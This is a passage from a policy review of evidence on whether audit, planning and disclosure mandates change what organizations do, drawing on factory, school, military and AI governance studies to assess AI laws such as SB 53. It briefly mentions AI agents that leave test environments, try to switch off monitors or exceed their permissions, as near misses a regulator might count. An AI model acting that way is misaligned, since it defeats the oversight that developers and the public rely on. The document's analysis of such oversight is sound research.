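The California researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims rather than by the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so a good inspection can make injuries appear to rise. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal government fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Compensation claims avoid this problem because an inspection does not change anyone's reasons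 for filing them.

AI incident reports have the same weakness as the logs. If New York developers report twice as many incidents in 2028 as in 2027, their models may have become more dangerous, or their staff may have become better at noticing and reporting them. To distinguish the two, a regulator would need data from outside the program, such as insurance claims or reports from companies that an AI agent attacked.

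### Required plans and promises to self-police

The AI laws now in force mostly require plans and documents, and the evidence on such requirements comes from studies without random assignment. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Like SB 53, these rules were management-based regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 factories to compare changes in states with and without such rules. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for example by substituting a safer chemical.

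This study is the best evidence that a planning rule can change industrial practice without specifying the changes. According to later accounts of the study, the additional reduction was about 30 percent and faded after roughly six years. Managers may have found the cheap improvements in their first few plans and then reused those plans. An AI developer could run out of cheap improvements sooner, or it could keep finding new ones because the technology changes quickly.

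The evidence is weaker because states that pass pollution-planning rules may also have more environmentalists, stricter inspectors or customers who care about pollution, which could also reduce releases. Factories also report their own releases, and a manager who has just written a plan for cutting toxic waste may measure the waste more carefully, which could push the reported number up or down.

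In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash drew on four empirical studies of programs that shape how companies manage pollution. They concluded that such programs can work, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make the programs the mainstay of environmental protection. They consider several design choices important, including whether a company must carry out its plan or only write one, how much information it must share with outsiders, and whether anyone audits it. SB 53 does well on the first, since a developer must comply with its own framework, but badly on auditing.

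Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied decoupling more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had formally committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of violations were less likely to keep it.

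Heavy surveillance helped, but explicit threats did not. One explanation is that companies that volunteer under threat mainly want the threat to go away, while those that volunteer freely already have managers who care and who can cite regular inspections when arguing with colleagues. The study cannot prove this, because facilities decided for themselves whether to commit.

Self-selection is an even bigger problem when a voluntary program admits only good performers. Levine makes this point about a federal program whose members have injury rates far below their industry average. A workplace must have a below-average rate to join and stay, so the low rates would appear even if the program did nothing. Comparing AI developers that signed the European Code of Practice with those that refused would have a similar flaw, because the more careful companies may be the ones that signed.

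### Programs that put someone in charge

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compares different employment programs that companies adopted for the same purpose. It combines a survey of 708 private workplaces with the workforce figures that those employers filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. The researchers could see when managers at each workplace introduced a program and whether the share of women and Black employees in management then changed.

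Programs that made someone responsible for the result had the broadest effects. These included affirmative action plans, full-time diversity staff, and committees that set goals and checked progress. After an employer created such a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19 percent, a Black woman by 27 percent, and a Black man by 12 percent. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity had the least effect, although they worked better at employers that had also made someone responsible.

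These are associations, even though the researchers compared each workplace with its own past. An employer that appoints a diversity committee may have just hired a chief executive who wants more women in management and would have promoted them without one. In *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), Dobbin, Kalev and Daniel Schrage studied 816 workplaces over 30 years and found that rules limiting managers' discretion, such as job tests and grievance procedures, could backfire. Such rules worked better where diversity managers or federal regulators were monitoring the employer.

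An AI developer has a similar choice. It could put every engineer through a course on catastrophic risk, which would be easy to document but would probably achieve little. Or it could make a named executive and a small committee responsible for reducing a particular number, such as how often internal agents exceed their permissions, and have them explain to the board every quarter why the number has or has not fallen.

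### How the AI laws compare

The programs that changed behavior in these studies had at least one of five features: a checker who did not depend on the company for work, someone who rechecked the checker's work, a responsible person inside the company, a countable outcome, and a regulator likely to act. No program had all five, and the studies do not show how much each one contributes. AI laws and bills include some of these features.

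| | California SB 53 | Illinois law | EU Act and Code of Practice | California AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | No checker required | The developer | The developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | The state |
| Who pays | No checker required | Ordinarily the developer | Ordinarily the developer, except for the Commission's evaluations | Unspecified in the sponsor's summary |
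| Who rechecks the checker | Nobody | No routine recheck known | The Commission could, through its own evaluations | No routine recheck known |
| Responsible people inside | Developers describe their governance, with no minimum | Much the same | Signatories promise adequate resources for responsible staff | State evaluators join the company's own staff |
| Countable outcome | Incidents above a high threshold | Incidents | Serious incidents | Incidents above a lower threshold |
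| Credible inspection | None; the Attorney General can sue | Annual audit from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate models and impose large fines | Evaluators inside the company |

The Illinois arrangement is close to Gujarat's old one, because the developer hires its own auditor. Illinois auditors will not necessarily invent results, though, because a well-known AI evaluator has a reputation to protect, while Gujarat's auditors competed mostly on price for customers who wanted only the paperwork. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with few firms, but that in the United States reporting has not stayed reliable even in very concentrated audit markets. An AI auditor also has very few potential clients, so if it offends one of six developers, it could lose a sixth of the market.

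AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but their sponsors' announcements leave open who would pay. The Gujarat trial suggests that who pays, and how, matters. A developer could pay the full cost without gaining influence if it paid into a common fund and the state set the fee. But if it negotiated the fee directly with the evaluator, it might regain some influence.

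Rechecking is the cheapest feature to add. Suppose an evaluator fabricates the results of ten tests, and a second evaluator reruns each test with a probability of 20 percent. The chance that all ten fabricated results go undetected is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Evaluators with access to a stored copy of the model could rerun tests without the expense of sending a team to a factory.

Copying the whole Gujarat system would be harder. Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors, and the board had dozens of certified firms for a fairly standard job. Far fewer organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and each may need months to learn a developer's systems. Where auditors need time to learn the job, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. A longer assignment helps an evaluator understand the company but also allows friendships to form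 with its staff.

### What nobody can count

All of these studies used measurements of what the program was supposed to change. The data came from instruments the engineering colleges placed in the wastewater, claims filed by injured workers, and employers' counts of their managers. Disputes about method remained, but if a program had no effect, there was a fair chance the data would show it.

Some AI safety work is just as easy to check. An evaluator can count how many employees have access to model weights, how often a monitor misses a planted violation, or how many serious alerts went unread for a week. The experiments are a reasonable guide for these tasks, and independent checkers would probably improve both the reports and the work.

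The California study could detect a 9 percent change because injuries are common in dangerous industries. The effect of a law on severe AI risks would be harder to detect because the events are so rare. Suppose each of six developers has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new law cuts that chance in half. The probability of seeing no catastrophe over ten years would be about 94 percent without the law and 97 percent with it, so the record would most likely show no catastrophes whether or not the law worked.

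Researchers could instead count near misses, such as agents that leave a test environment or try to switch off a monitor. These happen often enough to compare across companies and years. But as with any substitute measure, developers could work to lower this count without reducing the risk itself. The pollution limits in Gujarat didn't have this problem, because a factory whose readings fell and stayed low, even at unannounced visits, was putting less waste in the river.

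## Field studies and interviews: compliance in daily work

The measurements from Gujarat and California show that some programs changed what companies did, but they reveal little about how people in a workplace come to take a rule seriously or learn to work around it. To find that out, a researcher has to spend months in the workplace or talk at length to people who have. In a few such studies, researchers followed a formal program long enough to see what began as a formality become part of the job.

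### One standard, two groups of engineers

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for quality management. To earn a certificate, a company writes down its procedures, follows them, and has an outside auditor check that it does. The company still decides how good its product should be. California's SB 53 works much the same way but doesn't require an auditor.

For *Making Standards Stick* (2012), Kurt Sandholtz did fieldwork at a company that had adopted ISO 9000 and compared two groups of its engineers. One group kept the procedures mainly for the auditor and went on working as before, while the other made them part of its work. Both groups had the same employer and the same standard, so those factors can't explain the difference. Sandholtz attributes it largely to how the standard reached the engineers and whether it fitted their own idea of good engineering.

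Two groups can also differ in their managers, products and deadlines, and fieldwork can't hold those constant. But the comparison makes it doubtful that decoupling is a property of a whole company. A developer's security team could follow the safety framework closely while the people who train the models barely know its contents, so a single verdict on the company would be wrong about both groups.

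Outside auditors don't necessarily notice when practice differs from the written rules. *Decoupling of a management standard*, a comparison of 21 certified organizations in Bulgaria, found that managers followed some requirements of ISO 9001 but ignored others they had formally adopted, particularly those on documentation and the commitment of top management. The organizations kept their certificates anyway. The study warns that some of this may be peculiar to Bulgaria. For AI laws, the neglect of top management's commitment is more worrying than the neglect of documentation, because a risk program that executives ignore can't affect a release date.

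### How a ritual became real

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how the gap between a formal planning system and actual budgeting closed over several years at a government agency in a post-communist country. The system was supposed to allocate money by rational criteria, but senior officials at first ran it for show and kept settling budgets by bargaining. To make the show convincing, the agency recruited people with technical training, and these recruits believed in the system. As older officials left, the recruits gained influence and began to use the system to make real decisions.

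The officials wanted only to appear compliant, but they had hired people who would end the pretense. The same could happen at an AI developer that publishes a threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons as public relations and then has to hire biologists to test whether its models reach it.

The same mechanism can also work in reverse. If the people who believe in a program resign and their replacements see the framework as a form to fill in, the program can decay into a ritual even if its text stays the same. So it matters who takes the jobs that a mandate creates, and whether those people stay and get promoted. In Tilcsik's case, a ritual became a real program, but we can't tell from one agency how often that happens. Cases where the ritual never changed may also be less likely to be published, because they make less interesting articles.

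### What happened when a principal enforced the policy

Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). Like most American schools, it had officially adopted accountability, the idea that teachers should answer for their results, but let teachers run their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal took the policy literally and began to watch and direct what teachers did in class.

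Teachers called the result "turmoil." They had lost some autonomy, and Hallett thinks they had also lost their sense of what counted as good teaching and what to expect from day to day. They blamed the principal and organized against her. By the definitions used here, the school had moved from decoupling to coupling, and many people there were miserable.

Coupling can also make the work worse. Hallett's account is about conflict and meaning, and it isn't evidence that the children learned more. A badly designed AI safety rule might do less damage if a developer ignored it than if it were strictly enforced.

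In a later study of schools, Duncan found principals who had learned to avoid the turmoil. When states required formal evaluations of teachers, principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show," a lesson that matched district policy but differed from their everyday teaching. The principals did this to spare their staff stress, not because anyone had bribed them. The evaluations took place and the lessons met the standard, but the evaluators knew the lessons were performances.

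The embedded evaluators in California's AB 1 could have the same problem. An evaluator who has worked beside a team for a year will know which weeks are bad for a review, and may delay it out of kindness until the team is ready.

### The Nimrod safety case

Hollow paperwork is more dangerous in military aviation than in schools or planning offices. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a document meant to prevent this kind of accident had failed.

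Fuel had probably escaped near a very hot air duct and ignited. The design flaws were decades old, and a competent search for hazards should have found them. The Nimrod's safety case was meant to provide that search. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers list everything that could go seriously wrong, judge how likely and how bad each hazard is, and show what the operator has done about it. The British military had begun requiring safety cases only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so safety cases for old aircraft like the Nimrod had to be written long after the design was finished.

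The Ministry of Defence contracted the work to BAE Systems, a large defense manufacturer. A project team at the ministry was in charge, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, served as independent adviser. On paper, this arrangement was better than what most AI laws require today, because it had an expert author, a customer with strong reason to care about the result, and an outside check.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified," according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. BAE still gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ's staff supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports properly. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*,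 the ministry simply accepted that BAE had completed the task.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." One cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe don't look very hard for evidence that it isn't, and writing the case became a "tickbox" exercise. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the review's chapter on the ministry's reorganization, describes how savings targets and constant change also made airworthiness a lower priority there in the same years.

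Thirty years without a disaster is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has a 2 percent chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault. The chance of no such loss in 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, even though the danger is serious. AI developers have much shorter records and replace their models far more often, so an executive whose last five models caused no disaster has even less reason to assume that the sixth is safe anyway.

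One of the review's 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was to replace safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" that, among other things, would be "home-grown." This is compatible with the Gujarat experiment, in which audits improved when factories lost control over them, because the experiment was about checking an analysis rather than writing one. The people who run a system should write the analysis themselves, because much of its value lies in what they learn while writing it. An outsider, who has less to lose from an unwelcome answer, is better placed to check it. The ministry had contracted out the analysis, and its independent adviser then did very little checking.

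If so, AI developers should be careful about having consultants or AI agents write their risk reports. An agent might write a better document than a tired safety team, but the team would miss the chance to ask, while writing it, why a particular test has no result.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later told a nuclear industry audience that building a safety case, like maintaining a motorcycle, can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He may well be right, but it is not obvious how a legislature could require people to approach the work with the right attitude.

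The Nimrod inquiry is limited as evidence because it began with a disaster. The investigators knew which hazard had proved fatal, so they could easily see that someone should have classified it. The people who wrote the safety case had a long list of hazards and didn't know which one would matter. Nobody commissions a review of this length into a safety case that worked, so the Nimrod case can't show what share of safety cases are hollow. Haddon-Cave's judgment that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash is counterfactual, though it is plausible because the hazard was on the list.

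### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) explain in general terms how safety paperwork can become disconnected from safety. They use "safety work" to mean everything an organization does in the name of safety, and "the safety of work" to mean whether people come to harm. They divide safety work into four kinds, each of which has a counterpart at an AI developer.

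| Kind of safety work | What it does | A possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Expresses and sustains the belief that the organization cares about safety | The chief executive opens a company meeting with a talk on catastrophic risk |
| Demonstrated | Shows outsiders that the organization is safe | Staff publish a framework and a risk report |
| Administrative | Creates and maintains rules and procedures | Staff keep a register of risks and record who approved each test |
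| Physical | Changes the working environment itself | Engineers remove an agent's access to a production server |

Physical safety work acts directly on the danger. The other kinds may help indirectly, as when a risk register leads an engineer to the server in the last row. Rae and Provan complain that organizations tend to assume these kinds of work help without checking whether they do. After an accident, organizations often add more safety work, which may be as weakly connected to the danger as the existing work.

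Rae and Provan don't treat the rest as waste, since a company needs legitimacy to operate, but they see a problem when managers count it as prevention. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much safety work falls under each heading. It does suggest a question an observer could ask about any task in a developer's compliance program: if staff stopped doing it for six months, how would the models or the systems around them differ?

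### Eight developers and fourteen requirements

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a small software team at a startup as it worked through the EU AI Act. The startup makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers and had about ten people in development and related roles. Its products fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers was both the researcher and the company's AI governance officer. This method is called insider action research, in which someone tries to solve a problem at work and studies the attempt.

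Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) met for 90 minutes, the most paid time the leadership would spare. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what else they could do. Then all eight placed the resulting strategies on a chart of impact against effort. They filled in surveys before and after the session, and an outside facilitator took notes.

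The researchers found three patterns in how the team saw the rules.

| Pattern | Example | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance served a goal the team already had | Automatic logs of what the system does | Installed a logging tool that also helps engineers trace errors customers report |
| Existing practice already met the requirement | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Checked the product, found that its design already did this, and documented it |
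| The requirement seemed disconnected from the work | Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance | Planned diagrams and updates to existing records, while rating them high in effort and low in impact |

The logging rule is a small, clear case of coupling, because the logging tool is now in use and changes how the engineers find faults. They had already wanted such a tool for debugging, and one said that they had previously relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. The law may only have led them to do sooner what they would have done anyway.

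The developers rated the requirements largely by who would benefit, giving high marks to rules that helped users or themselves and low marks to rules that mainly helped auditors and regulators. Formal risk management fell in a corner of the chart labeled "Money Pit." The developers already looked for risks whenever they debugged or reviewed code, and they saw the auditable process as a rigid duplicate of that work.

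The main duties in the frontier AI laws are of this kind. If engineers at large developers react the same way, they will treat those duties as a chore and put their effort into work that also improves the product.

The startup developers' reaction might not carry over fully to frontier AI companies. They may have been right about their own company. A good engineer will find most of the hazards in a tool for training factory workers while debugging it, so a formal process may add little. Debugging won't show whether a frontier model would help a terrorist or deceive its overseers, so a separate search makes more sense there. A researcher who joined a developer to study deception in models would also share the goal of a duty to assess deception from the start, though product engineers at the same company might still see it as a money pit.

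Some of the disconnection came from the regulator. The Act promised small companies a simplified template for technical documentation, but eighteen months after enactment the template still didn't exist. The team couldn't tell whether to write the full documentation or wait. A company in that position will tend to do the minimum because it is uncertain, and an observer could easily mistake this for cynicism.

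The workshop seems to have changed some minds. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil," and the company turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tasks in the same tracking system as its ordinary software work. But the participants were answering a survey from a colleague who works on governance, soon after a session meant to improve their opinion of it. It is unknown whether their new views would hold under a tight launch deadline. Even after the session, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources.

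### What 161 studies can say

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's broad term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns.

The review reports that practitioners have become more aware of these issues, and companies have made the work more professional and routine and use more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their organizations, and the tools often don't fit the particular product or the stage of development. On the surface this resembles decoupling, since there is plenty of formal structure and less capacity to use it, but the same pattern could equally occur in a young profession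 that developed its tools before its skills.

Researchers learned this mostly through interviews, which 106 of the studies used. These studies averaged 27 interview participants each, or roughly 2,900 people in total if none took part twice. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about what they are doing, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 percent of the studies included participants in the United States, and nine included participants in Asia.

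This is a poor mix of methods for detecting decoupling. Hallett could compare the school's policy with the lessons because he was at the school. An interviewer at a technology company has to rely on employees to know about a gap between policy and practice and be willing to describe it, usually to a stranger and often under a confidentiality agreement. People who volunteer to talk about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so they may be both the best informed about the obstacles and the most frustrated by them.

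Such interviews also can't show how common a problem is. The startup's eight participants were most of its development team, so a result of seven out of eight describes that team quite well but is almost no evidence about the share elsewhere. Even if the eight had been a random sample of all AI developers, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47 percent to almost 100 percent.

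Interviews are much better at revealing mechanisms. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite earlier work by Ali and colleagues, who found that ethics workers at technology companies had to persuade people diplomatically because they lacked formal authority, and took on personal risk when they pressed a point. One credible account is enough to show that this can happen. An outsider can also use it to ask a frontier developer specific questions, such as whether anyone on the safety team can delay a launch without first persuading the person who set the date.

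The review is also too early to show the effect of the mandates for frontier developers. Its search ended in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply and before California passed SB 53. Its 161 studies therefore describe companies acting on voluntary principles, older laws or rules they expected. Deng and colleagues do think that expected regulation can lead companies to build capacity, as it did at the startup, which no high-risk rule yet covered. They also urge policymakers to prefer substantive accountability to procedural compliance. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in how regulators respond to that advice, though many critics of the industry would give the same advice.

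Most of this literature covers people who make ordinary products fairer, more private or easier to explain, and little of it covers frontier alignment teams. One exception is a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues of 51 experts from leading AI developers, universities and civil society. Nearly all agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and allow outside audits. This is evidence of what some insiders thought companies should do, but not of what companies do in the hours before a launch.

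A study of that afternoon would look more like Hallett's. A researcher would need to sit with an evaluation team through several releases, read the messages between safety and product staff, and track whether individual test results led anyone to change a model or a release date. Developers have reasons to refuse, including trade secrets, security and the risk that field notes will turn up in a lawsuit, and those that agreed would probably have the least to hide.

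### When complaints are a good sign

Critics of AI regulation could fairly cite the seven out of eight and say that engineers see these rules as a drain on their time. A supporter could reply that a program nobody notices probably isn't doing anything. Hallett's school was calmer before anyone enforced the policy, and Duncan's principals avoided conflict by making the evaluations less real. If a safety rule delays launches, takes computing power from other projects and lets a junior evaluator overrule a senior engineer, people will complain about it, and their complaints are some evidence that it is affecting their work.

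The reply is right but incomplete, and someone could use it to excuse any amount of pointless bureaucracy. Engineers also complain about forms that change nothing, and some rules take hold with little friction, as the logging requirement did at the startup. An observer therefore can't tell from friction alone whether a program is coupled to the work.

The content of the complaints is more useful. Engineers who say they spent three days filling in a risk register nobody reads are describing paperwork that is separate from their engineering work. If they instead say the safety team held back their model for three days over a result they consider a fluke, they are describing a program with some power, whether or not they are right about the result. It also matters who is complaining. If only the compliance staff are tired and the people who train and launch models have no opinion about the program,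 it probably hasn't affected their work.

Complaints may also change with time. In Tilcsik's agency, the system became ordinary only after new staff arrived, and the teachers in Hallett's school had built their careers under the old arrangement. A developer that enforces its framework for the first time will probably have its worst arguments during the first few releases. If the arguments then fade, either the engineers have begun to find problems earlier, so fewer results are a surprise at the end, or the safety team has stopped raising problems. A morale survey would look the same in both cases, but the dates on the test results and the changes made to the models afterward would differ.

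## Published AI documents compared with what was promised or required

Outsiders rarely see the dates and messages in an AI developer's internal records, but anyone can read what the company publishes. Several research groups have compared these published documents with what companies had promised or what a law required. The method is cheap, covers many companies at once and allows year-to-year comparisons. Its main weakness is that a company can improve its documents without improving its safety work.

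### Turning a promise into a checklist

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

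Scoring the companies' promises takes a lot of judgment. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product, and the researchers had to decide what would count as evidence of that. They gave a company the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both.

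Adobe failed because the researchers found no clear evidence that its AI ethics engineering team, which it said it had set up four years earlier, was empowered. Anthropic also failed, although it had written that speeding up safety work was a company-wide goal. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers credited them with requiring trust and safety assessments before launches and letting their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

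Another group of scorers could reasonably have given Adobe the point, or could have required proof that the team could stop a launch, in which case every company would have failed. A company also gets a zero on this item whether it has no such team or has a powerful one it never wrote about.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the combinations, but companies passed about half of the items, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. A court would have the same trouble deciding whether a company had complied with similar wording.

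### Scores on the White House commitments

The average company scored 53 percent. The table gives the average for each topic and the scores of five companies.

| Topic | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and origin of content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
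| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| All 30 items | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 13% |

Anthropic received all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. Excluding those items would lower its score only slightly, from 80 percent to 77 (20 points out of 26). But a company with 11 points, four of them received for the same reason, would drop from 37 percent to 27.

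The figure for weight security is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its detailed results give 23 percent. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores zero on this topic in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Changing the three yes-or-no answers about Palantir is enough to move the industry average by six points.

The scoring also gave credit for good steps but subtracted nothing for bad ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child safety organizations, even though, as the researchers note, the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

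A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

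### Safety frameworks on the eve of the mandates

Safety frameworks suit this method better than the White House commitments do, because the document being scored is itself the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

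These numbers depend heavily on the benchmark, which comes from an earlier paper led by one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos. Researchers with other ideas about good risk management would have produced different scores, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison among the companies is harder to dismiss, because a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Developers therefore can't claim that stronger commitments are impossible for the industry.

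The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the companies' best answers would give a governance score of 75 percent, while the median score was 20 percent. More than half of the companies scored zero for having a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

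*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI models, covers frameworks from the same twelve companies and gives a much more favorable impression. It records which of nine elements each framework contains, without scoring them. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

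The two studies' findings are compatible because METR counted stated intentions to set up oversight, while Stelling and colleagues looked for specific people and procedures. A legislator who read only METR's table might conclude that the industry had already dealt with accountability.

The wording of the frameworks explains much of the difference. METR lists xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, and quotes its framework, which describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize." xAI could use none of them and still comply with that wording. Stelling and colleagues found similar language in most of the frameworks, often in commitments to the most important steps, such as pausing development. Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

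A developer with the median score could reach 54 percent in a week by copying the best paragraphs from its competitors' frameworks, without making its models any safer. SB 53 makes published promises binding, which should discourage empty promises but also gives companies' lawyers a reason to remove firm ones. Lower framework scores in a few years could mean that companies had become less careful, or only that they had stopped making promises they weren't keeping.

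Both studies date from December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline. Researchers could apply the same criteria again and see whether developers covered by the law improved more than others. This would be harder under the European Code of Practice, because its signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. The Code asks for measurable risk tiers, whereas Stelling and colleagues often found undefined words such as "severe" or "acceptable."

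Some indexes cover more than frameworks. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute uses 33 indicators in six areas of company practice, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100, covering how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Using more indicators makes it harder for a company to raise its score by rewriting one document. But Wang and colleagues observe that all such projects are limited by the lack of public information about what happens inside the companies.

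### New York City's hiring law

The clearest test of an AI mandate already in force comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and gender bias and must post a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants about the tool, but the law doesn't prohibit them from using a biased one.

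For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in the fall of 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The results were similar for the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

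The researchers could not conclude from the 5 percent rate that many employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging the decision. Two employers could therefore buy identical software and only one would have to audit it, depending on how each described its hiring process.

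An employer with no audit on its website might therefore use no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, not have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had the audit done and kept the result private. The researchers call this "null compliance," in which outsiders cannot tell whether missing documents indicate a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, a change in practice that left no audit for the students to find.

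The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results.

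They probably weighed the fine against the risk of a lawsuit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, while a posted ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger lawsuit. The researchers can't prove that employers hid bad results on a large scale, though one employer did take down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Executives faced a similar problem when they reported weak controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

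Even a posted audit may tell applicants little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from software vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the model or its training data.

City officials could have resolved some of this by questioning employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department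 relied on complaints to find violators, but 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

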